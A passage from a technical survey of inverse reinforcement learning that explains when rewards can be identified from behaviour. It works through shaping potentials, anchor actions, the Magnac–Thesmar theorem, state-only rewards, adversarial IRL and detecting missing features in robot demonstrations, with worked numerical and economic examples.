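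Not knowing the sign of λ is far worse. A negative λ describes an agent that favours actions with low Q. If we flip the signs of both R and λ, Q and V change sign too, so every ratio Q/λ and every action probability stays the same. An agent that seeks R therefore behaves identically to one that avoids −R in every environment, and no amount of data can distinguish them. The learner can exclude −R only by assuming that the agent seeks reward rather than avoids it.

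*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, although softmax models tolerate many other errors that models assuming perfect optimality do not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that softmax models tolerate any error in the size of λ but no error in the discount factor.

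A tiny error in γ can matter this much because a potential can be as large as we like. Suppose the agent with states x and y has zero reward and discounts by 0.9, while the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.99. Under that assumption, adding a potential of 100 at y does not affect behaviour, so the learner may return rewards of 0, −99, 1 and 100 for x-stay, x-switch, y-stay and y-switch. With the real discount factor, a trip from x to y and back is worth −99 + 0.9 × 100 = −9. The observed agent chooses each action half the time, but the learner's reward implies that with λ = 1 the same agent would stay at x more than 99.9% of the time. A larger potential would make the error larger.

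### The economists' version

In the economists' dynamic discrete choice models, each action receives a random shock at every step that the observer does not see. The agent takes the action with the highest Q plus shock. Kang considers shocks that follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random quantities, with mean zero and unit scale. Kang proves that this agent then has the same Q values and policy as the entropy-seeking agent with λ = 1, so an observer could not use any record of states and actions to tell them apart.

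The proof compares a single decision in the two models. With Gumbel shocks, the probability that an action has the highest value after the shocks are added is the softmax probability, and the expected value of the best option is log Σ exp(Q). Maximising average Q plus entropy gives the same probabilities and the same value. Since the next state has the same value in both models, they agree at every earlier step.

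For one pull of a lever, with rewards of 0, −0.511 and −0.916, this value is log(1 + 0.6 + 0.4) = 0.693. In the entropy model, it is the sum of an average reward of −0.337 and an entropy bonus of 1.030. In the economists' model, the agent gains the same 1.030 by pulling each lever when its shock is favourable.

How we interpret the noise determines whether a machine that pulled A every time would help the agent. In both models, the machine would reduce the agent's payoff from 0.693 to 0, but if the noise is plain error, it would raise the payoff from −0.337 to 0. The choice probabilities are identical in all three cases, so we can't tell from them whether the agent is better off choosing for itself.

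The equivalence also means economists had the main identifiability result first. Kang reports that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that utilities producing the same choice probabilities differ only by a state-dependent potential. Cao and colleagues later gave the corresponding result for entropy-regularised IRL, the machine-learning version of the problem.

### What the learner can predict anyway

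Some predictions don't depend on the missing potential. Van der Laan and colleagues use the simplest reward in the consistent set, log π(a | s), which comes from setting v to zero. It differs from the true reward only by shaping, which changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point. The learner can therefore work out how much better one policy is than another without finding the true reward. It can't compare starting points in this way, which is why the mouse's favourite chamber couldn't be determined.

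The same trick predicts what happens when an option disappears. If someone removes lever A, the agent should pull B 60% of the time and C 40%, since their ratio stays at 3 to 2. In longer problems the learner must recompute the values with the smaller action set, but the potential still cancels. These predictions hold only if the softmax formula is right and the discount factor and transition probabilities stay the same. The trick also can't predict how often the agent would pull a lever it has never had, because log π has no entry for it.

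### How much data does it take?

Theorem 1 assumes that the learner knows every probability exactly. In practice it has to estimate them, which is hard for rare actions. If an agent takes an action once in a thousand choices, there is a 37% chance that a thousand observations contain no example of it. The estimated probability is then zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The problem is worse when the agent is less noisy. With λ = 0.1, the mouse would take the wrong action only about once in 8,100 choices, so in principle its mistakes would still reveal its preferences, but learning them would take many observations.

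Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assume a minimum probability for every action to limit such errors. They extend the description of the consistent set to continuous states and bound the error for N observations. If the agent's Q values vary smoothly with the state, the squared error shrinks roughly like N to the power −2β/(2β + d), where d is the number of dimensions of the state and β measures the smoothness. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in twenty. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, even when the learner already knows the potential, so no method can achieve a faster rate without further assumptions.

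One such assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They count error only in directions that affect behaviour, and assume that no combination of the features amounts to pure shaping. Their lower bound matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when transitions are deterministic and the true reward is such a sum. They leave open whether any method can be both statistically optimal and fast enough to run when transitions are random. They also extend the identifiability result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the reward is known up to shaping and changes on events of probability zero.

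To recover a specific reward, the learner must estimate the policy and also solve an equation for the values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives separate error bounds for these two stages. Kang points out that the data usually contain only one next state for each recorded choice, so a simple squared-error fit of the value equation counts randomness in the transitions as error in the values. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this bias.

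More data cannot determine the potential either. Economists usually fix it by taking the reward of one action in each state as known. Belomestny and colleagues instead choose the consistent reward with the smallest average square, weighted by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. This always gives a unique answer, but they are clear that they are choosing among equivalent rewards, not discovering the true one. For the agent that chooses evenly between staying and switching, their rule returns zero everywhere, even if the agent's real rewards are 0, −0.9, 0.1 and 1.

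## Does a "do nothing" action settle the reward?

An anchor action is an action whose reward the learner takes as known in every state. It is usually some form of doing nothing, with a reward of zero. Including it in the action set gives the learner extra evidence, because the agent chooses whether to take it. Separately, knowing its reward fixes the potential, which behaviour alone does not determine.

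Suppose an agent has two levers, A and B, and pulls A 62.5% of the time. With λ = 1, the learner can infer that A's reward is log(0.625/0.375) = 0.511 higher than B's, but not whether the agent likes pulling levers at all. Now suppose the agent can also do nothing, and it pulls A 50% of the time, pulls B 30% of the time and does nothing 20% of the time. Adding this option lets the learner infer that the reward for A is 0.916 higher than the reward for doing nothing, and that the reward for B is 0.405 higher. But the reward for doing nothing is itself unknown (the agent might enjoy the rest or find it dull), so the rewards are still identifiable only up to an additive constant. If the learner also knows that doing nothing has a reward of exactly zero, the rewards for A and B must be 0.916 and 0.405.

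The grid of 100 squares with five moves had 500 unknown rewards and 400 equations. If one of the five moves is an anchor, its 100 rewards are known, which leaves 400 unknowns for the 400 equations. An action with a known reward of 3 in every state would work equally well as the anchor, even if it isn't a "do nothing" action.

The anchor can settle the reward only if the agent's choices are noisy. If an optimal agent always pulls A, we learn only that A is worth at least as much as B and at least zero. A reward of zero for all three options also fits this behavior, so the anchor doesn't rule out the degenerate reward.

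### The Magnac and Thesmar theorem

The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that exactly one reward function on state-action pairs fits a softmax agent if the learner knows the agent's policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the reward of one action (the anchor) in every state. Kang proves this in three steps, assuming λ = 1 and an anchor a₀ with reward zero.

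The first step uses the ratios of the probabilities, which give every Q in a state once we have the anchor's.

The second step finds V by writing the anchor's Q in two ways. The softmax formula gives Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + log π(a₀ | s). By definition, Q(s, a₀) is also the anchor's immediate reward, which is zero, plus γE[V(s′)], where the average is over the states that may follow the anchor. Equating the two gives

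V(s) = γE[V(s′) | s, a₀] − log π(a₀ | s)

The equation no longer contains the unknown reward, and only one V satisfies it. The largest gap between any two solutions is at most γ times itself, so it must be zero because γ < 1.

The third step recovers the rewards. We get Q(s, a) = V(s) + log π(a | s) for every action, and then subtract the value of the future:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′) | s, a]

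For the agent with two levers, let the discount factor be 0.9. There is only one state, so the equation for V is V = 0.9V − log 0.2, which gives V = 1.609/0.1 = 16.09. The discounted future value is 0.9 × 16.09 = 14.48 whatever the agent does, and subtracting it from Q gives the reward. Lever A has Q = 16.09 + log 0.5 = 15.40 and a reward of 0.916. Lever B has Q = 14.89 and a reward of 0.405.

With more states, most of the calculation is in the second step, which adds up the discounted values of −log π(a₀ | s) along the path the world would take if the agent did nothing forever. If the agent rarely chooses to do nothing in some state, it must have better options there, and −log π(a₀ | s) measures how much those options are worth to it.

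The theorem doesn't let the learner work out the discount factor as well. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that Magnac and Thesmar also showed the learner can't separate the discount factor from the rewards using choice probabilities alone, unless we restrict the agent's preferences.

### Where anchors come from

The standard example in economics is John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines. The choice for each bus is whether to replace the engine or keep running it, and the state is the engine's mileage. Kang describes replacement as the anchor, with a cost that is part of the model and isn't estimated. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a different account, in which Rust assumed that replacing an engine costs the same at every mileage and that a bus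 with zero mileage costs nothing to run.

These assumptions identify the rewards, including the cost of replacement. If there are n levels of mileage, the first assumption gives n − 1 equations and the second gives one, which together determine the n free values of the potential. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any n independent equations would do, and that every such set is equivalent to stating one action's reward in every state. Researchers can therefore rely on an anchor without stating it explicitly. Rust's assumptions could be false. For example, if a worn engine sells for less than a newer one, the net cost of replacement would depend on mileage.

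When the agents are firms, the natural anchor is staying out of a market. Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) brought this idea into machine learning with *Deep PQR*, which they tested on airlines' decisions about which markets to enter. PQR stands for policy, Q and reward, the order in which the method estimates them. It trains a neural network to imitate the agent, solves a version of the second step for the anchor's Q, and then computes the other rewards. Geng and colleagues prove that this recovers the true reward when the policy and transitions are known, and they bound the error when the method has to learn the transitions. An earlier method, adversarial IRL, needed deterministic transitions and a reward that didn't depend on actions.

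Deep PQR learns the anchor's Q from the occasions when the agent took the anchor, so it does badly if the agent rarely does nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* removes the need for a single anchor. The learner only has to know some average of the rewards in each state:

Σ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s)

Here μ is any fixed set of weights on the actions, and g is the known average reward under those weights. An anchor puts all the weight on one action. To find the reward, the learner computes the Q values of an imaginary agent that follows μ and receives log π(a | s) − g(s) at each step. In each state, it then subtracts the weighted average of the Q values from each Q value and adds g(s). If we give the three options in the lever example equal weights and an average reward of zero, the rewards are 0.476 for A, −0.035 for B and −0.441 for doing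 nothing.

The average can come from data. In medicine, for example, records of patients' outcomes under standard care could supply g, if the outcomes measure what the doctors were trying to achieve. In a simulation with 20 actions, adding a separate sample of outcomes gave more accurate reward estimates than anchor methods that used behaviour alone. Van der Laan and colleagues use the same condition and derive confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward.

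*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) keeps the single anchor but avoids estimating the transition probabilities, which is hard when there are many states. Its method matched or outperformed existing ones in tests on Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space. All these methods make it easier to compute the reward for a given anchor, but none provides a way to determine from behaviour whether the anchor is right.

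### What a wrong anchor does

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true of behaviour in the original environment, where some reward with the anchor at zero perfectly explains anything the softmax agent does. A false anchor therefore never causes a bad fit there.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which can stay or switch between two states, x and y, with a discount factor of 0.9, has the shaped rewards as its real ones: 0 for staying at x, −0.9 for switching from x, 0.1 for staying at y and 1 for switching from y. The agent chooses each action half the time. A learner that uses "stay" as its anchor, with zero reward in both states, gets V = 0.9V + log 2, so V ≈ 6.93 in both states. It then infers a reward of zero for every action.

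Now suppose that both actions at y lead back to y. The agent can collect 1 at every step by pulling the switch there, and it does so with probability 0.71. This also makes reaching y more valuable, so the agent leaves x with probability of about 0.68. The learner still predicts a probability of 0.5 in both states.

The anchor was right at x and only 0.1 too low at y, but the equation for V adds up the anchor's reward over all future steps. If the agent stays at y forever, the anchor is 0.1 too low at every step, so the learner's V(y) is too low by 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, V(y) would be too low by 10.

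A slightly worse anchor reverses the inferred reward. If the learner assumes staying at y is worth −0.1, it infers rewards of 0, 0.9, −0.1 and −1, which is −R. After the change at y, it predicts that the agent will pull the switch there with probability 0.29. The reversal is possible only because the agent originally chose evenly.

### Which predictions survive

Many predictions about changed conditions are the same under every anchor, so Kang and colleagues go too far when they write that methods that leave the potential open make counterfactual analysis impossible. If the anchor is wrong, the inferred reward differs from the true one by a shaping term, Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]. This error doesn't affect a prediction about behaviour if the difference is still a shaping term after the change in conditions.

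Adding a known amount to some rewards changes the true and inferred rewards equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Removing an action is also safe, as with the levers. Multiplying every reward by the same number is safe too, because it only multiplies the potential by that number. But if we multiply only some of the rewards, the difference no longer has the right form. The same happens if we change the transition probabilities or the discount factor, because the term γE[Φ(s′)] was calculated from the old ones. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the only reward changes that are safe for all transition probabilities are adding known amounts, multiplying every reward by a common factor and shifting every reward by a constant.

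Adding an action is riskier than removing one. The prediction still holds if the new action is a mixture of old ones, such as tossing a coin to decide between staying and switching, and its reward and transitions are mixed in the same proportions. For any other new action, the learner needs to know its reward on the same scale as the others, and a wrong anchor distorts that scale differently in each state.

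In studies of firms, these distinctions can decide whether a subsidy seems to work. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) shows that a firm's decisions to enter and leave a market aren't enough to separate its entry cost, its fixed operating cost, and the scrap value it recovers when it leaves. Researchers most often set the scrap value to zero, which makes the estimated entry cost equal to the true entry cost minus the scrap value. Some set the fixed cost to zero instead, and the estimate then equals the true entry cost plus all the fixed costs the firm would pay if it stayed forever.

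In a numerical example from Kalouptsidi and colleagues, the true entry cost is 9, the scrap value is 10, the fixed cost is 5.5 and the discount factor is 0.95. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero finds that firms receive 0.5 for entering, since −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both models reproduce the firms' current behaviour exactly.

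If the government pays 0.9 towards the cost of entry, both models also predict the firm's response exactly. But suppose it announces a 10% cut in entry costs instead. For the real firm this is the same 0.9, yet the predictions now differ widely:

| | Before | True effect | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
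| Chance of staying when demand is medium | 80.9% | 69.6% | 81.4% | 0.4% |
| Gain in value for a firm outside when demand is low | – | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

With the scrap value set to zero, the subsidy acts as a tax in the model, because it reduces by 10% a payment that firms supposedly receive for entering. With the fixed cost set to zero, the subsidy seems to be worth 11.35, so firms appear to enter and leave constantly to collect it.

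A change in transitions can also reverse the predicted effect. In an example from Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, shops have to own land, and the average price of land falls by 10%. At any current price, firms now expect lower prices later. Firms outside the market delay entry because land may soon be cheaper, and firms already in it are more likely to sell before the price drops. A model with the scrap value set to zero predicts the opposite for both groups.

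Some changes in transitions don't cause this problem. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki discuss a study of how uncertain demand affects an industry, with the scrap value set to zero. They judge this assumption harmless if the variables that drive demand don't affect scrap values. In another study, of how a 20% devaluation would affect exporters, the same assumption is safe only if firms that leave foreign markets have no foreign assets to sell.

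Even adding a known amount to rewards isn't safe when several agents respond to one another. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that a subsidy to one firm changes its behaviour and therefore how its rivals respond. For each firm, the others' behaviour acts like part of the transition probabilities, so changing rewards also changes transitions.

Some measures of welfare depend on the anchor even when behaviour doesn't. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) finds that predicted market shares don't depend on the normalisation, but that welfare levels and percentage changes in welfare generally do. In the lever example, removing lever A lowers V by 6.93 whichever option we set to zero. That is a 43% loss if doing nothing is worth zero, because V falls from 16.09 to 9.16, but a 100% loss if A is worth zero, because V falls from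 6.93 to 0.

### Checking an anchor against other data

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested an anchor on the real decisions American field owners make each year about whether to plant crops. Scott had earlier set the costs and benefits of "no crops" to zero, apart from the market return on the land. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead estimated them from farmland sale prices, assuming that a field's price equals its value V to the owner. Once V is known, the rewards can be calculated without an anchor. The table gives the average estimates in dollars per acre, excluding market returns.

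| Years since the last crop | Planting, if "no crops" is zero | Planting, from land prices | "No crops", from land prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −722 | −1,229 | −2,380 |
| 1 | −2,584 | −1,119 | 470 |
| 2 or more | −5,071 | −4,530 | −455 |

The data are statistically inconsistent with all three values in the last column being zero, although the 470 alone is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In this data set, "no crops" includes pasture and hay as well as idle land, so it is not a true "do nothing" action.

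Both sets of estimates predict the same long-run response to a lasting rise in the returns from crops. They predict different responses to a fertiliser tax, which Kalouptsidi and colleagues model as an increase in the cost of replanting, and some of these responses differ even in direction. The land-price estimates rely on their own assumption about how the land market works, and the fields that are sold might be unusual. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that these fields looked much like other American fields, with no sign that their use changed after the sale.

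## What does limiting the candidate rewards gain and cost?

Restricting the form of the reward can replace an anchor. In the mouse's cage, assuming that rewards depend only on the chamber was enough to identify them up to a constant, even without knowing the reward of any particular action.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Two rewards produce the same softmax policy only if they differ by a shaping term, Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)], where Φ is a potential function over states. If both rewards depend only on the state, this term must be the same for every action in a state. According to Kang, state-only rewards are therefore identifiable up to an added constant exactly when only constant potentials meet this requirement.

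The agent in the earlier example can stay or switch between x and y, with a discount factor of 0.9. At x, the shaping term is Φ(x) − 0.9Φ(x) for staying and Φ(x) − 0.9Φ(y) for switching. If these are equal, then Φ(x) = Φ(y), so the potential is constant and can only add a constant to the reward.

This works because the two actions lead to different states. Suppose instead that both actions at x lead to y and both actions at y lead to x, so the agent has no influence over where it goes. The shaping term is then Φ(x) − 0.9Φ(y) at x and Φ(y) − 0.9Φ(x) at y, and we can choose Φ to give these two numbers any values we like. Every state-only reward therefore fits, including the constant ones and −R.

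Cao and colleagues also work out which policies have a state-only explanation at all. One exists exactly when some function v satisfies, for every state s and every pair of actions a and b,

λ log(π(a | s)/π(b | s)) = γ(E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b])

In the grid of 100 squares with five moves, this gives 400 equations for 100 unknown values, instead of 500 unknown rewards. Each new action now adds one equation per state and no unknowns, so an action with new effects can remove ambiguity.

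If transitions are deterministic, we can check identifiability by drawing links between states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them. The state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. In the ordinary cage, the mouse can reach both chambers from the left one, so they are linked. If every action moves the mouse to the other chamber, it can't reach both from the same chamber in one step, so they are not linked.

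When transitions are random, the linking condition needs an extra requirement. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an earlier version of the condition, which Cao and colleagues found too loosely stated. Under that version, a single action that could lead to any state would link every state, even though the behavior of an agent with only one action reveals nothing about its reward. Cao and colleagues therefore also require each state to have at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

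### Rewards that stay the same until a known end

Rewards can depend on actions and still be identifiable if the agent stops after a known number of steps, T, and the reward function stays the same throughout. The learner must also know the value of the final state, which is often zero. The agent's policy changes as the end approaches, and these changes give the learner extra evidence about the reward.

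Suppose the agent's real rewards are the shaped ones from before: 0 for staying at x, −0.9 for switching from x, 0.1 for staying at y and 1 for switching from y. An agent that expects to continue forever chooses evenly between staying and switching, so it seems indifferent. With one step left, only the immediate reward matters, so the agent prefers to stay at x and switch at y. The better action's reward is 0.9 higher in each state, so with λ = 1 the agent takes that action 71% of the time.

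If the agent is at x with two steps left, it chooses evenly again, even though staying has an immediate advantage of 0.9. The learner can infer that starting the last step at y is worth 1 more than starting it at x, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 cancels that advantage. The softmax formula for V then implies that the reward for staying at y is 0.1 higher than the reward for staying at x. The learner now knows all four rewards up to a constant. But the agent chooses evenly at every step except the last, so a learner that never saw the last step couldn't distinguish these rewards from rewards that are all zero.

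Cao and colleagues give two general conditions. The first, full access, means that the agent can reach every state from its starting state in exactly T − 1 steps, so the learner can observe a last choice everywhere. The second is full action-rank. For each possible sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, we compute the row

e(s₀)ᵀ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γᵗ P_{a₀}P_{a₁}…P_{a_{t−1}}

Here e(s₀) is a column with 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state, and the product of transition tables is the identity matrix when t = 0. The row gives the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state if it follows that sequence. The environment has full action-rank if there are as many linearly independent rows as states.

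The rows matter because the learner's unknowns are the values of the states at the last step. Each sequence of actions gives one equation for these values, and its row contains the coefficients. With T = 2 and starting at x, staying gives the row (1.9, 0) and switching gives (1, 0.9). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2, which is enough for two states. If both actions lead to the other state, the only row is (1, 0.9), and the reward remains unidentified.

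With full access and full action-rank, at most one unchanging reward fits, up to a constant. With full access alone, the ambiguity remains.

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic environments with no reward after the last step in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In these environments, the difference in total reward between any two complete routes from a fixed starting state can always be inferred from a softmax agent's behaviour. Dividing each route's total among its steps is harder and requires a sufficiently varied set of routes. If the agent can get from every state-action pair to every other, this division is possible with a long enough horizon exactly when the lengths of all possible loops have no common factor above 1, so one loop of length 1 is enough.

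They apply this to a neuroscientist who uses a maze containing cheese, scents and traps to learn what mice want. The maze should let the mouse stay where it is. Staying resembles an anchor action, but it helps because it keeps the mouse in the same place, and its reward can be unknown.

When transitions are random, the agent's behaviour may provide no evidence about the reward. In a counterexample from Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, every action sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent chooses all actions equally often because none of them changes its chance of reaching that state. It would behave the same way if the reward were constant or had its sign reversed.

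### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL for large problems in which the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities. It trains a policy to imitate an expert and a classifier to tell the expert's moves from the policy's. For a move from s to s′, the classifier uses the score

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and estimates the probability that the move came from the expert as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the imitating policy. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the policy to fool it. If the policy comes to match the expert exactly, the best classifier answers one half every time, which requires f = log π(a | s). The hope is that g will then be the reward, while h takes up the shaping.

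Kang proves that g is the true reward up to a constant under four restrictions, and shows what goes wrong without each of them:

| Restriction | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The true reward and g depend only on the state | Any h fits if g changes to compensate, so the full shaping ambiguity returns |
| Transitions are deterministic | The score varies with the random next state, but log π(a \| s) does not, so an exact match may be impossible |
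| Every state can follow some other state or itself, and all states are linked | Unlinked groups of states can each have a different constant, and h is undetermined at states the agent never enters |
| Training reaches an exact match | The score reflects an unfinished contest between classifier and policy |

Replacing h(s′) with its average over possible next states makes a match possible under random transitions, but the reward may still not be identified. Suppose one action leads to room B and another leads to room A or C with equal probability. A potential of 1 at A, 0 at B and −1 at C averages 0 after either action, so the choice between them gives no evidence against this potential. Identifying the reward requires other actions that rule out every such potential.

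Fu and colleagues tested the restriction to state-only rewards in randomly generated environments with 16 states and four actions, where the agent earned a reward only for acting from one particular state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, while the version that allowed action-dependent rewards returned a shaped reward. When they changed the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to optimal behaviour, but the other reward led to behaviour only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

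The advantage was less complete in the experiment with the simulated ant that lost the use of two legs. The state-only reward led to a score of 130, compared with −59 for the copied policy and 316 for training directly on the true reward. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, where conditions didn't change, the restriction lowered adversarial IRL's score from 1,840 with action-dependent rewards to 892 with state-only ones.

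### Features and priors

A reward built from weighted features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a table, also avoids the shaping ambiguity if no combination of the features amounts to pure shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assumed this condition. With such a reward, the learner has to find only one weight per feature, however many states there are.

Bayesian IRL instead gives each candidate reward a prior probability and updates it using the observed behaviour. The prior can favour one of two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, but the behaviour doesn't change their relative odds. If the prior odds are 3 to 1, they are still 3 to 1 after a million observations. A reward with a prior probability of zero also stays at zero, whatever the agent does.

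*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that existing methods get a unique reward only by adding restrictions, which are often unstated. That reward may therefore reflect the choice of hypothesis space more than it reflects the agent.

### When the true reward is outside the space

Suppose the agent stays 70% of the time in both x and y, with λ = 1. If its reward depended only on the state, its behaviour at x would imply that v(y) − v(x) = log(0.3/0.7)/0.9 = −0.94, while its behaviour at y would imply that the same difference is +0.94. No state-only reward can satisfy both equations, but a reward of 0.85 for staying and 0 for switching explains the behaviour.

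Given equal numbers of observations from the two states, a learner that considers only state-only rewards would find that a constant reward fits best. That reward implies that the agent is indifferent and stays half the time. If the agent stayed in 70 of 100 observed choices, that would be four standard deviations above the expected 50, so the learner could easily detect the problem by checking its predictions against the data.

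It could also relax the restriction. Cao and colleagues suggest fitting v to the equations by least squares, then computing a reward that may depend on actions. For this agent, v is the same in both states, and the reward is 0.85 higher for staying than for switching. This reward is correct if the agent simply dislikes moving, but the agent would behave the same way if its real reward also included a potential-based shaping term.

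A false restriction can also bring back the reversed preference. Suppose the cheese is still worth 1 per step to the mouse, but crossing the doorway now gives it a shock worth −10. Crossing from the left and staying with the cheese is worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, so an optimal mouse stays on the left and gets 0. If the learner sees only this and assumes that rewards attach to chambers, it concludes that the left is at least as good as the right. This rules out the mouse's real preference for the right chamber and allows the reverse. If the learner also sees that a mouse starting on the right stays there, only rewards that are equal in both chambers remain.

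Allowing rewards on state-action pairs would avoid this error, but it would also remove a possible warning that the agent doesn't follow the softmax formula. A restricted set of candidate rewards can fail to fit the agent's policy, but every policy that gives each action some probability has a state-action reward that fits it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the method still returns a well-defined reward when the agent doesn't follow the formula, and that this reward may be wrong.

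Small departures from the hypothesis space may do little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where an expert isn't quite optimal for its real reward, but a nearby candidate reward explains its behaviour. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert's own behaviour, apart from the usual estimation error. This is less reassuring when a feature is missing, because there may be no nearby candidate.

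### Detecting a missing feature

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tried to make a robot recognise when none of its candidate rewards explains what a person is doing. The robot represents a reward by a list of feature weights, θ, and assumes that people choose noisily among possible movements. It infers θ together with β, the inverse of the noise level λ, which measures how closely the person's movements follow that reward. Since doubling θ and halving β would give the same predictions, Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1. If every θ fits best with a low β, the robot has reason to suspect that its set of candidate rewards is incomplete.

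Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's candidate rewards involved only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right reward. When they instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the candidate rewards took into account, β was low for every candidate.

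The method failed when the same instruction came with a different starting position. Some people's paths happened to avoid the laptop as well, and the robot confidently inferred from one of these that the laptop was what mattered. Other people took a shorter path past the laptop, and when given one of those paths, the robot correctly recognised that it couldn't explain the movement. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the robot was less confident but still favoured the laptop explanation. A missing feature is hard to detect when it varies together with a known one, and more demonstrations help only if some separate the two.

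β can also be low when the candidate rewards include the right feature, because the robot may measure that feature differently from the way people understand it. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot measured by adding up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path. The best path by this measure drops straight to the table, but most people lowered the cup gradually, which made them look inconsistent. A single demonstration left the robot unsure which feature mattered, but all 12 together favored the right one.

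The second part of the work studied physical corrections, where a person pushes the robot while it moves. The robot estimates β by comparing the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes almost straight down, which is efficient. Someone trying to turn the cup upright may also move it towards the table, but only as a side effect, so the push changes that distance inefficiently. In pushes from 12 more people, β was significantly higher when the robot's known features included the one they were trying to correct (p = 0.0017).

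The robot uses this estimate to decide how much to learn from each push. Bobu and colleagues compared it with a standard method that treats every push as evidence about the known features. Another 12 people used both methods on four tasks without being told how they worked. The cup was too high above the table in two tasks and tilted in the other two. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first saw the path they were supposed to teach, so the researchers knew what the robot should learn.

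When the feature was missing, the new method ended significantly closer to the desired features than the standard one (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less during learning. When the feature was present, the two did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push it can't explain avoids learning something false but doesn't learn the missing feature.

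Bobu and colleagues tested only small sets of candidate rewards, and they expect it to become harder to detect that none is correct as the set grows. A larger set is more likely to contain a wrong reward that explains any one demonstration well enough for the remaining error to look like ordinary noise. The robot would then need many varied demonstrations to rule out every candidate.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a similar signal to decide what to ask. It gives each feature its own β, because a person may attend carefully to some parts of a task and neglect others. If a robot's distance from a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may care but have been busy keeping a cup upright. The demonstrations can't distinguish these explanations, because a weight near zero and a β near zero both make the feature irrelevant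 to the predicted movements.

Their robot compares each feature's variation with simulations in which an agent does or doesn't optimise that feature. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this method recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random or simply collecting more demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to correct the robot's beliefs and then to choose questions about which of several movements people prefer. Both methods start from a given list of candidate features, so they can uncover a neglected feature only if it is on that list.

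## What if the learner is wrong about the agent's options?

A learner can usually list a caged mouse's alternatives, but for a person it often has to guess them, especially when the behaviour doesn't look like a choice at all. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating anything a person does as a noisy choice from some set of options. The learner then asks which reward would make that choice likely. Their formula adapts the softmax rule:

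P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′)))

Here c is what the person did, C is the assumed choice set, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. As before, β is 1/λ. The function ψ, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, maps each option to robot behaviour. It is needed because the reward applies to what the robot does, not directly to a sentence or a button press.

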